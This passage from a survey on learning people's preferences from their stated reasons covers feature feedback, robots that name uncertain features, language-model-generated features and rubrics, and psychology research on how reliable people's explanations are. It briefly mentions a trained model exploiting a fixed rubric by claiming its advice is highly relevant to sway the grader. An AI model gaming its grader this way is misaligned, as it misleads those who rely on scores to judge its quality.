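In the methods above, a reason shifts the learner's estimates by degrees, but in discriminative feature feedback, the classification method mentioned earlier, it is a strict condition. Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues introduced the method in 2018 in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*. They distinguish it from feedback about what is typical of a category, for example that the word "filibuster" suggests an article is about politics. A discriminative feature only has to separate one category from another, as stripes separate a zebra from a horse, even though many other animals have stripes too.

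The learner keeps a list of rules, each based on an example it has seen. Dasgupta and colleagues ran it on descriptions of 101 animals, with a program as the teacher. The first animal was a frog, so the learner guessed "amphibian" whenever no rule applied. It therefore called a worm an amphibian and cited the frog. The teacher gave the correct category, "other", and replied that a worm, unlike a frog, has no backbone. The learner added a rule that animals without a backbone belong to "other". The rule later misclassified a termite, and the teacher replied that a termite, unlike a worm, has six legs. The learner narrowed the rule to animals with neither a backbone nor six legs. After 14 mistakes, it classified every animal correctly.

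Like the earlier limit on mistakes, the guarantee assumes m groups of examples that single features can separate. The learner makes at most m² mistakes, or 100 for ten groups. Every mistake either creates a rule with one condition or adds a condition to an existing rule. There is at most one rule per group, and each added condition permanently excludes at least one other group from the rule, so no rule can have more than m conditions. In the worst case, the algorithm makes at least (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 mistakes, which is 36 for ten groups. If the teacher uses only k different features, the limit falls to km.

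The method resembles a critique query in that the teacher can name a feature the learner has never used, as long as the learner can compute it. A recommender could use the method by citing a past choice: "I thought you'd like this hotel because you liked the Garden." The guest might reply that the Garden was quiet.

However, strict conditions represent trade-offs poorly. A guest may accept some noise for a much lower price, and a little more noise for an even lower price. To represent this, the learner would need a separate group for each combination of noise and price that changes the decision, and the limit on mistakes grows with the square of the number of groups. A linear utility needs only two weights to represent the same trade-off, one for noise and one for price.

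### When the robot names the feature

So far the person has supplied the reason, but in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (May 2026), Merker and colleagues have the robot name the feature it is unsure about. The robot finds this feature by looking at how much each feature varies across people's demonstrations. If someone carries a cup past a laptop at distances of 10, 35, 20 and 50 centimetres but always keeps it within two degrees of upright, they were probably paying attention to the tilt, not the laptop.

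A variance in centimetres isn't comparable with one in degrees, and some features naturally vary more than others. The researchers therefore simulate demonstrators who care about a feature and others who ignore it, and record how much the feature varies in each case. The robot then looks for the set of neglected features that best explains the variances it observed. Four features give 16 possible sets and eight give 256, so a language model first removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task.

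High variance doesn't show why a person neglected a feature. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy keeping the cup upright. The robot therefore tells them that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for new demonstrations that focus on that distance. It learns the weight of that feature mainly from the new demonstrations, and the other weights from the original ones.

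Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. In the first condition, the robot only asked for more demonstrations. In the second, it first showed how it would currently do the task. In the third, it named the neglected feature, which the researchers supplied to make sure it was correct. The table shows the average change in the quality of the robot's behaviour, as a fraction of the range between the worst and best available movements.

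| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward | Workload, out of 100 | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The difference in reward is statistically significant but small, and it depends on how the robot weighted the demonstrations. When the robot weighted them all equally, naming the feature led to a change of −0.017, no better than the alternatives. When it gave the new demonstrations extra weight in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Naming the feature seems to have helped largely because the robot then knew what people were trying to show.

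After hearing that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants kept the cup as far away as possible in their demonstrations, while others showed a safe working distance and so moved it closer than they had before. Naming a feature directs people's attention to it but doesn't tell them what kind of answer the robot needs.

### Turning the uncertainty into better questions

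Asking for more demonstrations makes more work for a person who has already found the feature hard to demonstrate. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), Merker and colleagues replace the new demonstrations with comparisons, in which the person watches two movements and picks one.

If the robot started with the weights it inferred from the original demonstrations, it could be confidently wrong about the neglected features. For example, if the cup happened to pass close to a person several times, the robot may infer that this distance doesn't matter, and it would then need its first questions to correct the error. The researchers therefore adjust the robot's prior, meaning its starting beliefs about the weights. The robot keeps what it learned about the features that people demonstrated well. For the neglected features, it discards its estimates and treats all weights as equally plausible.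 For features that the language model classified as irrelevant, it assumes weights near zero. It then asks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most, which will usually involve a neglected feature.

In simulations with a robot carrying either a cup or a sharp utensil, this prior improved the robot's behaviour over the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. But if the robot wrongly classifies a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards good information and has to relearn the feature's weight.

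The robot also tells people which feature to focus on and interprets their answers as judgments about that feature alone. This speeds up learning at first, but in simulations with one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The robot can't learn from answers about the laptop alone how much extra distance from it is worth a slight tilt of the cup. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the person's attention again as the robot becomes more certain.

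Another 12 people answered questions with and without the adjusted prior, and with and without the explanation. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and the combination worked best. The F values were 126.7 for the prior, 71.9 for the explanation and 15.3 for the extra benefit of combining them, where anything above about 4.8 is significant with 12 participants. The explanation also made the questions easier to answer and reduced reported workload from about 25 to about 17 out of 100. Participants' rankings of the four versions did not differ significantly. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others.

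These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers told the robot which features were neglected, used simulated demonstrations to create the initial gaps, and gave the participants four goals to apply. The study shows that directing attention helps when the robot has correctly identified the neglected features, but it doesn't test the whole process from a person's own careless demonstration to a corrected reward.

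### Reasons outside the list

Basu and colleagues have passengers choose from a fixed list, and Peng and colleagues match people's descriptions to known features. Like both of Merker and colleagues' methods, these approaches can determine the weight of an underspecified feature but can't discover a missing one. A robot with no feature for the distance to a person can't measure how much that distance varies, and will never report uncertainty about it.

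Making people choose a reason from a fixed list can make the learner more confident in a mistake. Suppose the passenger in the earlier example preferred drive A because it braked gently, and picked "distance from other cars" as the closest available answer. The learner would still raise the probability that only distance matters from 33% to 59%. Without the feature question, that probability would have stayed at 33%.

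Peng and colleagues' method of swapping the features a reason doesn't mention suggests a way to notice the problem. Suppose a guest explains a choice of hotel by saying "it's quiet", and the learner has no feature for noise. The guest mentioned none of the learner's features, so the learner can swap all of them between the two hotels. Each hotel then has the other's entire description, and the learner has to rank the first description above the second and the second above the first. No weights can do both, so the separability test fails after a single answer. The learner can then add quietness, which the guest has already named, as a new feature instead of looking for the closest match on its list.

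## When the machine proposes the reasons

A guest who prefers one hotel to another may not know why, or may not want to type an explanation. A language model can suggest reasons, such as the quiet street or the size of the rooms, and the guest's choices or corrections then determine which ones count. Some earlier critiquing recommenders also suggested critiques, but only from attributes in the catalogue, while a language model can suggest any reason it can describe.

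### From pairs of options to a list of features

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) build a feature list for films this way. Their program takes 100 pairs of films, some similar and some very different, and has a language model give five reasons for preferring each film in a pair. It merges these 1,000 reasons into about 50 themes and then into a final list of ten features, including humour, suspense, action and suitability for families.

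The program then scores every film on every feature. The language model compares two films at a time, for example by judging which is funnier, and each film appears in about 30 comparisons per feature. The program presents each pair in both orders and discards any verdict that changes with the order. A Bradley–Terry model turns the remaining verdicts into scores. Each film also has an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its description, and the program looks for a direction in the embedding space that predicts the scores. The method resembles the earlier search for a "violent" direction but needs no tags from users.

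*FaST* starts from a questionnaire with fewer than 100 questions. GPT-4o receives all the questions and their possible answers, but not users' choices, and lists 20 features, describing the lowest and highest score for each. A smaller model rates every answer from 1 to 5 on each feature, and the system averages the ratings, weighted by their probability. If the model gives a 40% probability to a 3 and 60% to a 4, the score is 3.6. Using only the most likely rating made predictions less accurate, in one case by nine percentage points.

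To fit a user's weights, the system extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. The probability that the user picks answer r is

P(r) = e^u(r) / Σ e^u(r′),

where the sum covers all the answers to that question. The system finds the weights that make the user's actual picks most probable. With only 20 weights to fit, this took about seven seconds for eight users on an ordinary processor. Retraining a whole reward model for each of them took about 50 minutes on a powerful graphics chip.

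### Twenty features and a barbarian

The researchers tested the system on two sets of simulated users. In the first, ten fantasy characters each chose among three actions in 129 situations. In the second, eight users each chose among four answers to 100 general questions. These eight users differed in whether they preferred answers that were child-friendly or expert, concise or detailed, and humorous or impersonal. GPT-4o wrote the options and made the choices for every user in both sets. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted choices it had not seen, after learning from 64 situations or 50 questions.

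| Method | Fantasy characters | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| Language model shown the user's past choices | 45.5% | 30.0% |
| Reward model retrained for each user | 63.9% | 72.0% |
| Weights on 20 discovered features | 69.4% | 75.3% |

The language model in the second row was small, and a current model would probably do better. The comparison with the retrained reward model is more useful. That model fitted its training choices almost perfectly but did worse on new ones, while a model with 20 weights had much less capacity to memorize.

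Named weights also make some errors easy to notice. The character Grog is a barbarian who loves battle and acts on impulse. His weights on direct action (0.26) and caution (−0.18) fit that description, but his largest weight, 0.35, is on "risk assessment", which is supposed to measure how far an action involves evaluating or reducing danger. The scoring model may have given high scores to actions that were simply dangerous, or the weight may compensate for a related feature. A real user could have pointed out the mistake, but the system has no step for users to correct their weights.

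### Letting people correct the model

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested machine-proposed reasons with 899 people. Each person made 20 choices, either between films to watch or between actions in moral dilemmas. One group only made choices. Another also saw three statements after each choice, such as "You aren't into action intensity", and affirmed or removed each one. A third group could change the strength of each statement on a five-level scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

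The learner combines choices and corrections by finding the weights w that minimize

−Σ log P(choice) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + (μ/2)‖w − w̄‖².

The first part favours weights that make the person's choices probable, and the second keeps the weights small. The third pulls them with strength μ towards w̄, the weights that the corrections imply.

Suppose a viewer picks a film that scores one unit higher than the alternative on both humour and action. With λ = 0, μ = 1 and no corrections (so that w̄ is zero), both weights are 0.34, because the choice can't separate them. If the viewer then affirms a liking for humour, with a strength of 1, and removes the statement about action, the weight on humour rises to 1.20 and that on action falls to 0.20.

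Even without corrections, the discovered features predicted people's choices more accurately than ten random directions in the embedding, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 points for films. Random directions are a weak baseline, but the features also did at least as well as the ten directions along which the options vary most. Using features that people can read therefore did not reduce accuracy compared with these unnamed directions.

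The corrections had a less consistent effect. The table shows the gains in accuracy, in percentage points, over using the same features and choices without corrections. The researchers calculated the gains twice, once with the settings used during the study and once with settings they tuned afterwards on other participants' data. The last column shows how much people preferred the summary of their tastes that included their corrections, on a six-point scale where positive numbers favour that summary.

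| Task and type of correction | Gain, original settings | Gain, tuned settings | Preference for corrected summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +1.8 | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | +1.1 (not significant) | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films, affirm or remove | +0.1 (not significant) | −0.7 (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films, five levels | +0.5 (not significant) | +2.6 | +1.37 |

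People liked the corrected summaries most for films, where the corrections improved accuracy least. The summaries they judged came from the original settings, under which neither kind of correction significantly improved predictions about films. People may have liked these summaries partly because they had just approved many of the statements in them. They also rated the corrected model's prediction for a new pair of options higher, which suggests that familiar wording wasn't the only cause. However, each person rated only one prediction from each model.

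Corrections helped most when the learner had data on only a few choices, which is also when a real recommender most needs help. But the participants could only keep, remove or adjust the statements they saw. Someone who had picked a film for its lead actor could remove all three statements but could not mention the actor.

### Learning which questions to ask

A language model can also suggest a topic and leave the answer to the person. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to do this using written profiles of film viewers. A profile might list comedy and action as favourite genres, Steven Spielberg as a favourite director, and a taste for silly humour.

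A larger model sorts the facts in each profile from general to specific and writes a question that would reveal each one. A program then deletes the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific. Each deletion creates an example that trains the smaller model to take the remaining facts and produce the question that would recover the deleted one. The smaller model learns to ask first about broad topics such as genre, then about directors and tone, and then about details such as special effects.

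In the tests, the model asked a simulated viewer up to ten questions. The researchers compared the reconstructed profile with the original using ROUGE, a measure of overlap in wording that runs from 0 to 1. Training raised the score from 0.40 to 0.68. The researchers did not test whether the reconstructed profiles led to better film recommendations.

This training favours questions about things that profiles usually contain. A language model wrote the profiles from people's film ratings, and when a profile didn't answer a question, the program recorded "No Preference". Some viewers refuse to watch films in which a dog dies. If such a viewer's profile doesn't mention this, a question about it counts as wasted, even if the answer would matter more to the viewer than anything about genre.

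### Criteria that change during training

In language model training, the list of criteria can grow without anyone answering questions. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for marking an answer. A grader, usually another language model, decides which criteria the answer meets, and the score is the total weight of those criteria divided by the highest possible total. A rubric is therefore a linear utility whose features are all 0 or 1.

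A model trained against a fixed rubric can learn to exploit it, for example by telling the reader that its advice is highly relevant, which can convince the grader that it is. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, respond by adding criteria during training. For each prompt, a separate language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current model and one from an earlier version. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. Removing duplicates leaves about eight. The procedure is close to coactive critiquing, except that a language model supplies both the reason and its weight.

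Rezaei and colleagues prove a bound that plays a similar role to the missing-features term in the coactive critiquing bound. The error in each training step is at most a constant times the sum of the absolute weights of the missing criteria, because each criterion adds either nothing or its full weight to the score. If the missing criteria have weights of 3 and 2, the score is wrong by at most 5, and adding the criterion with weight 3 reduces that limit to 2.

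The proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric matters and has the right weight. If the language model adds an irrelevant criterion with a weight of 4, the limit on the error rises from 2 to 6. One of the paper's own examples shows how easily this could happen. For a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, the rubric rewards answers that mention limewater turning milky. The paper suggests that a good answer might also earn credit for adding that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so this criterion would reward a mistake.

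Even so, growing rubrics improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics written by people. The tests included human-written rubrics without the added criteria, so the trained model wasn't just satisfying criteria that another model had generated.

Later systems also revise or remove criteria. *RARE* (2026) tracks when a criterion gives full credit to all eight answers to a prompt and so no longer distinguishes them. Switching to a revised rubric gave an advantage of 0.12 points after five more training steps and 0.79 after twenty. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) puts new criteria on probation, makes them dormant when the fault they describe stops appearing, and eventually retires those that remain uninformative. *MetaRubric* (2026) rewrites existing criteria, changing 30% to 61% of them on three datasets. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) compares whole rubrics in a way that discourages unnecessary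 criteria, though the language model making the comparison can misjudge answers it cannot verify.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that changing the criteria also makes progress harder to measure, because a higher score may reflect a different standard. It suggests keeping broad criteria such as factuality and safety constant while the detailed ones change. A recommender has the same problem if it adds features and then compares this month's satisfaction scores with last month's.

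### The case for an open vocabulary

With an open vocabulary, a designer doesn't have to anticipate every criterion. If a guest cares about thin walls, a language model can add that feature even if nobody thought of walls when building the site. The model can also suggest thin walls as a possible reason to a guest who slept badly but hasn't worked out why. The FlatFinder studies showed that people state more preferences when the system gives them something to react to.

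Unusual people may also need unusual weights more often than unusual features. Grog's strong taste for direct action was unusual among the characters, but "direct action" was an ordinary feature. GPT-4o had written all of his possible actions, and they tended to be too polite for him. A language-model judge gave the actions he chose an average of 2.87 out of 5 for how well they suited his character, compared with 3.46 for all ten characters. Yet those choices were enough for *FaST* to learn the direction of his preferences, and the new actions it then generated for him scored 3.30.

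The number of features doesn't seem to have been the limit either, since asking GPT-4o for 40 features instead of 20 did not noticeably improve the predictions. This is weak evidence about real people, however, because GPT-4o also invented the characters and made their choices. A simulated user is unlikely to have a criterion that the same model wouldn't generate.

### What the model leaves out

Even under these favourable conditions, none of the 20 discovered features measures length, although the eight users with general questions differed in only three ways and one was whether they wanted concise or detailed answers. The closest feature measures how "precise and detailed" an answer is, so no weight on it can represent a preference for answers that are exact but short. Wojtowicz and colleagues' method did list conciseness when they applied it to chatbot answers. A language model can describe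 length, but whether length gets onto the list depends on the procedure.

That method also misses some reasons, because several of its steps favour common tastes. The prompt instructs the language model to imagine "a large, diverse group of people" and to give general reasons. It rules out "It has better acting" because that is a judgment of quality, although some viewers choose films for the acting. The program then looks for the most common themes, and for films it kept the ten features on which the options varied most. This is a sensible way to build a list that thousands of people will share, but the list would probably omit less common reasons, such as avoiding films in which a dog dies.

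Repeated training can make common tastes more dominant. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied language models that generate answers, judge them and learn from the result over several rounds. The mix of features behind the preferences drifted further from the original mix with each round. To counter this, they keep the proportions of 25 predefined features constant, which protects minority tastes on the list but can't add others.

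*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites a proof that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some true reward that the criteria don't help predict at all. The proof doesn't show that any real person has such tastes. But even a system with an open vocabulary uses a finite list at any given moment, so it needs a way to detect missing criteria.

### Plausible reasons and correct ones

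A language model can also propose a reason that sounds right but had nothing to do with the choice. This is easier to test on a reward model than on a person, because researchers can change an answer slightly and score it again. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4o pairs of answers and asked why a reward model had scored one higher. To test each proposed reason, they added the quality it named to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. If the reason was right, the first answer's score should rise and the second's should fall.

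GPT-4o's reasons passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Some failures may be due to clumsy rewriting. Smaller models that He and colleagues trained on the results of such tests reached 38% to 48%. Reward models may respond to odd details that wouldn't influence a person, so people's reasons could be easier to guess. But a person, unlike a reward model, can agree with a wrong guess because it sounds reasonable.

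The film experiment is consistent with this, since people approved statements that did little to predict their choices, but no group in it answered an open question. The earlier trials of critiquing recommenders favoured critiques that people composed themselves, but those critiques could use only a fixed set of attributes. A more direct experiment would ask some people an open question and show others a list of proposed reasons, then compare how well each group's answers predict new choices. Adding a few reasons inferred from a stranger's choices to the list would show how readily people accept whatever they are shown.

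A learner can reduce the risk by asking the open question before showing its own suggestions. It can also check a reason that someone accepts. If a guest agrees that noise explains a choice, the learner can offer two hotels that differ mainly in noise and see which the guest picks.

When the record contains a contradiction, the learner can check whether each suggestion would resolve it. In the earlier Garden example, "quiet" would, but "good value for its location" would not if it is just a weighted sum of price and distance. The learner can check dozens of suggestions this way and show the traveller only those that pass. If none do, it can still ask the open question.

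## Whether stated reasons are the real reasons

Suppose a guest chooses the Garden over the Tower and explains, "It's quiet." The learner adds quietness as a feature, but the explanation could be misleading in several ways. The guest may have preferred the Garden because it came last on the page, without realizing it. They may care even more about breakfast but not have thought of it. They may want a good night's sleep and assume that a quiet hotel will give them one. Or they may not have cared much about noise until they gave it as a reason, and then started choosing hotels for their quietness.

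### Can people tell why they chose something?

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

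On this view, people explain a choice by looking for a plausible cause. In another of the studies, students read a sad scene from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read the description said it increased the impact. The other students were shown the description afterwards and predicted almost the same effect. Both groups seem to have relied on the same theory about what moves readers.

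Such a theory can be correct, and Nisbett and Wilson accept that people's explanations are often accurate when the real cause is also a plausible one. They also admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. In some of the studies, the hidden influence may have been small but decisive, so people could have been right that something else mattered more.

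With identical stockings, a learner could catch a false reason. If a shopper said "this pair is softer", the new softness feature would have the same value for every pair and couldn't explain the choice. False reasons are harder to catch with hotels, which differ in dozens of ways, so a guest can nearly always find a plausible difference in favour of the one they picked. A simple precaution is to shuffle the options, so that a habit of choosing the last one doesn't consistently favour the same features.

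People can even explain choices they didn't make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the switch immediately in only 13% of these trials, and in at most 26% when later reports are included.

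Independent raters rated explanations of switched choices as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some people cited a feature only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had originally chosen. In a later study with abstract patterns as well as faces, Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found that people often remembered the switched choice as their own. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many participants miss such switches even when researchers account for attention, engagement and social pressure.

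A traveller who taps the wrong hotel may therefore give fluent reasons for choosing it, and the learner can't detect the mistake from how sure the traveller sounds. But the experiment doesn't show that people invent the reasons for their real choices. When comparing two faces, a person may have no clear reason to remember, but they can compare two rental homes by rent and number of rooms.

### Better results for homes and films

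In 2006, in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson and colleagues observed that Nisbett and Wilson's article was still widely cited but no research programme was continuing its work. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, have since tested how well people can report what drives their choices, using choices much like those a recommender deals with. Each participant made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films, with nine attributes of each option shown in a table, then rated how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight each person gave each attribute, and compared these weights with the ratings.

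The correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. The researchers described the first of these tasks to 147 decision scientists, whose predictions averaged 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

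To test whether people were just observing their own behaviour, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to someone else and paid that person for guessing the weights accurately. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. They had the same kind of evidence as a preference learner, so the comparison suggests that people know something about their weights that is hard for others to infer from their choices. This knowledge is most useful early on, because after 100 choices a program can estimate the weights without asking, as the researchers' own did.

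The results don't contradict the stocking study. The table showed all the relevant attributes, and the researchers shuffled the order of both the attributes and the options. A person could accurately report how much weight they gave to size without knowing that they tended to pick the option on the right. Participants also rated attributes from a list, which is closer to a feature query than to a critique query. They had first described their choices in their own words, but the paper does not analyse those descriptions.

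Accuracy varied from almost perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics that Morris and colleagues measured reliably predicted it, including scores on questionnaires about self-reflection and insight. A learner therefore has to check people's reasons against their choices to find out whose reasons are reliable, because asking people how well they know themselves won't identify them.

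### Objectives people recognize but don't mention

People can give true reasons for a choice and still leave out others that are just as important. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in choosing a degree programme or a summer internship. The students then saw a master list of about 30 objectives, ticked the ones relevant to them, and marked which of those they had already listed.

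| | Degree, first study | Degree, second study | Internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the analysis | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Relevant objectives they had listed | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Relevant objectives they had not listed | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Participants who had not listed their most important objective | 10% | 35% | Not reported |

In each study, students failed to list more than half of the objectives they later called relevant. In the internship study, they rated the objectives they had missed almost as important as those they had listed, with averages of 6.8 and 7.4 out of 9. These students were choosing real internships and had spent a week thinking about the question.

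Seeing an objective on a list could also persuade people that it matters. To check whether the internship students were approving everything, Bond and colleagues added a made-up objective, the chance to mentor other employees, to the importance ratings. Its average rating was only 2.9, which is reassuring, but this is only one item. Some of the recognized objectives may also have been ways of achieving something already on the student's list, such as making good contacts to find a job.

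Answering a critique query is less demanding, because the person only has to explain one choice. But a guest who cares about breakfast may leave it out of many answers in a row if neither option brings it to mind. A week of reflection didn't solve this problem for the students, so repeating the same open question may not solve it either.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, attribute these omissions to people not considering a broad enough range of objectives and not thinking deeply enough about each kind. In three experiments, people listed more objectives, without a drop in quality, when the researchers showed them category names, or warned them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to do better. Other methods, including giving examples of objectives, helped less.

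A learner could use this by following up "it's quiet" with "Was there anything about the room, the service or the area?" Like suggested options, the question can remind guests of forgotten preferences, but it doesn't suggest a specific answer. It still relies on the designer's categories, so it doesn't help a guest whose concern fits none of them.

### When a reason stands in for something else

Decision analysts distinguish fundamental objectives, which people want for their own sake, from means objectives, which they want because they lead to something else. The same words can express either. Bond and colleagues give the example of students who want to increase their knowledge, some because they enjoy knowing more and others only because it could raise their salary.

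Viappiani and colleagues show how a means objective can mislead a recommender. The student with the seven rental listings doesn't care what type of home she rents, but if the system asks, she may say "apartment" because she expects apartments to be unfurnished.

If the system treats this answer as her real wish, it adds 300 francs to the cost of any home that isn't an apartment, instead of adding 300 francs for furniture. As before, it also adds 300 francs for a home 10 or more minutes away. Four of the seven listings are enough to show the effect.

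| Listing | Rent | Type | Furnished | Minutes away | Cost using "unfurnished" | Cost using "apartment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | Room | yes | 17 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 600 | Apartment | no | 14 | 900 | 900 |
| 4 | 600 | Studio | no | 5 | 600 | 900 |
| 7 | 800 | Apartment | no | 7 | 800 | 800 |

The system now recommends listing 7, although listing 4 would suit her just as well for 200 francs less. "Apartment" and "unfurnished" have the same value for all seven listings except listing 4, the unfurnished studio, which is her best option.

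Viappiani and colleagues blame this problem on systems that make people answer questions about particular attributes in a particular order. An open critique query avoids part of it, since the student can say "unfurnished" straight away. But she can still give a substitute for what she really wants, especially when she can't observe the thing itself. For example, a shopper who can't judge a camera's quality may ask for a brand with a good reputation.

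A learner can ask why the person wants the stated feature. "Why an apartment?" would probably reveal that the student wants an unfurnished home. However, she may want that only because she owns a bed, in which case a furnished room would suit her just as well if the landlord were willing to empty it. Further questions soon reach goals such as comfort, which no housing database records. The learner needs only a feature that it can compute and that matches what the person wants across all the options it might propose, not the person's ultimate goal. "Unfurnished" matches what the student wants better than "apartment" does.

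### When explaining a preference changes it

All of this assumes that the person has a preference before anyone asks about it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, cite a 1995 paper by the psychologist Paul Slovic for the view that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them. If so, asking for reasons could influence the preference it is supposed to reveal.

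Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every course on every attribute. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a control group's did.

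Wilson and Schooler suggest a different mechanism for each exercise. Analysing reasons can draw people's attention to suboptimal criteria, which they then use to choose. Rating many attributes can make people's judgments more moderate, so that the options seem more alike. Learners that ask people to rate a long list of features risk causing this second effect.

Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for a recommender, which should find the jam a particular student enjoys. A student who changes their mind after some thought hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that the new attitude may be better informed and less impulsive. They still expect harm in some cases, because they assume people often form satisfactory preferences when left to themselves.

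Coactive critiquing offers some protection, because the explanation comes too late to influence the improvement it explains, but it can still influence the next one. Suppose a guest likes a hotel's atmosphere, struggles to describe it, and says "it has a pool". If they then start choosing hotels with pools, the new feature will predict their choices well, even if they never swim. The regret bound for coactive critiquing can't show whether this has done the guest any good, because it assumes that their true features and weights never change.

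Consistent choices are weak evidence that a preference existed before the question was asked. A 2003 paper by Dan Ariely and colleagues describes "coherent arbitrariness", in which an arbitrary number can influence how much people are willing to pay for something, but their later valuations are consistent with the first. Schilbach (2020), in *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, teaches this finding from economics alongside Nisbett and Wilson's related work.

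### What people say about AI answers and how they rate them

An October 2026 study by Chen and colleagues compares several kinds of stated preference with people's actual ratings. It uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Participants first rated the importance of seven attributes, such as being factual, creative or safe. They then held a median of six conversations each. At the start of a conversation, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. After the conversation, they rated how well their favourite answer did on each attribute and how much that attribute had mattered to their choice.

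The researchers also computed 12 features from the text of each answer. Seven were meant to match the attributes in the survey. To measure "factual", for example, they counted numbers and capitalized words (other than the first word of a sentence). The other five measured properties the survey had not mentioned, including length. Of all 12, length had the strongest association with the scores. Among answers to the same message, those one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher.

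People's reasons were barely associated with these computed features. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the association between a reason and the matching text feature was about 0.01, and the association with length was about 0.03. The association with the person's own rating of the answer on that attribute was 0.55. Someone who said they had chosen an answer for being factual usually thought it was factual, whether or not it contained many numbers. Part of this last association may be artificial, because people gave both ratings at the same time and in similar words.

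These reasons were ratings of fixed attributes, so they resemble answers to a feature query. The participants' written comments are closer to critiques. Using simple text rules, Chen and colleagues found that 7% of participants had asked for shorter answers at least once and 24% for longer ones. People who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their scores, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more. A one-standard-deviation shift toward requests for shorter answers was associated with a drop of about 0.8 points in the value of extra length. The result was similar using only comments from earlier conversations. The relative priorities participants gave in the survey did not predict how much they valued length.

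The match between words and behaviour was far from complete. Requests for shorter or longer answers showed no detectable link to the scores in the same conversation, where coactive critiquing would apply them first. But the scores were for the opening answers, and the comments could have concerned a later part of the conversation. The text rules also found only about a fifth of the requests a human reader would have noticed.

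The practical benefit was also small. A model that used no personal information correctly predicted which of two answers a person would score higher 65.8% of the time. Adding the person's comments from other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, and adding the survey answers brought no detectable improvement. A better model of what people like in general raised it by 1.11 points. People differed considerably in how much they valued length, but six conversations were too few to estimate reliably how much any one person valued it.

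### A wrong reason or a wrong measurement?

A person may say that factual answers matter but not give higher scores to answers with more numbers in them. One possible explanation is that the person doesn't know what influences their scores. Another is that they do reward answers they consider factual, but the count of numbers doesn't measure what they mean by "factual". Chen and colleagues call this second case a measurement mismatch.

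Better measurement can help show which explanation is right. If people don't know what they reward, a better measure of "factual" should make little difference. If the measure is at fault, a better one should show that people who say they care about facts do reward them more. Chen and colleagues therefore measured each attribute in three ways. The last column shows how many more rating points an attribute was worth, on average, to people who gave it a priority one standard deviation higher.

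| Measure of an attribute | Difference in rating points |
|---|---|
| One text feature designed to match it | 0.00 |
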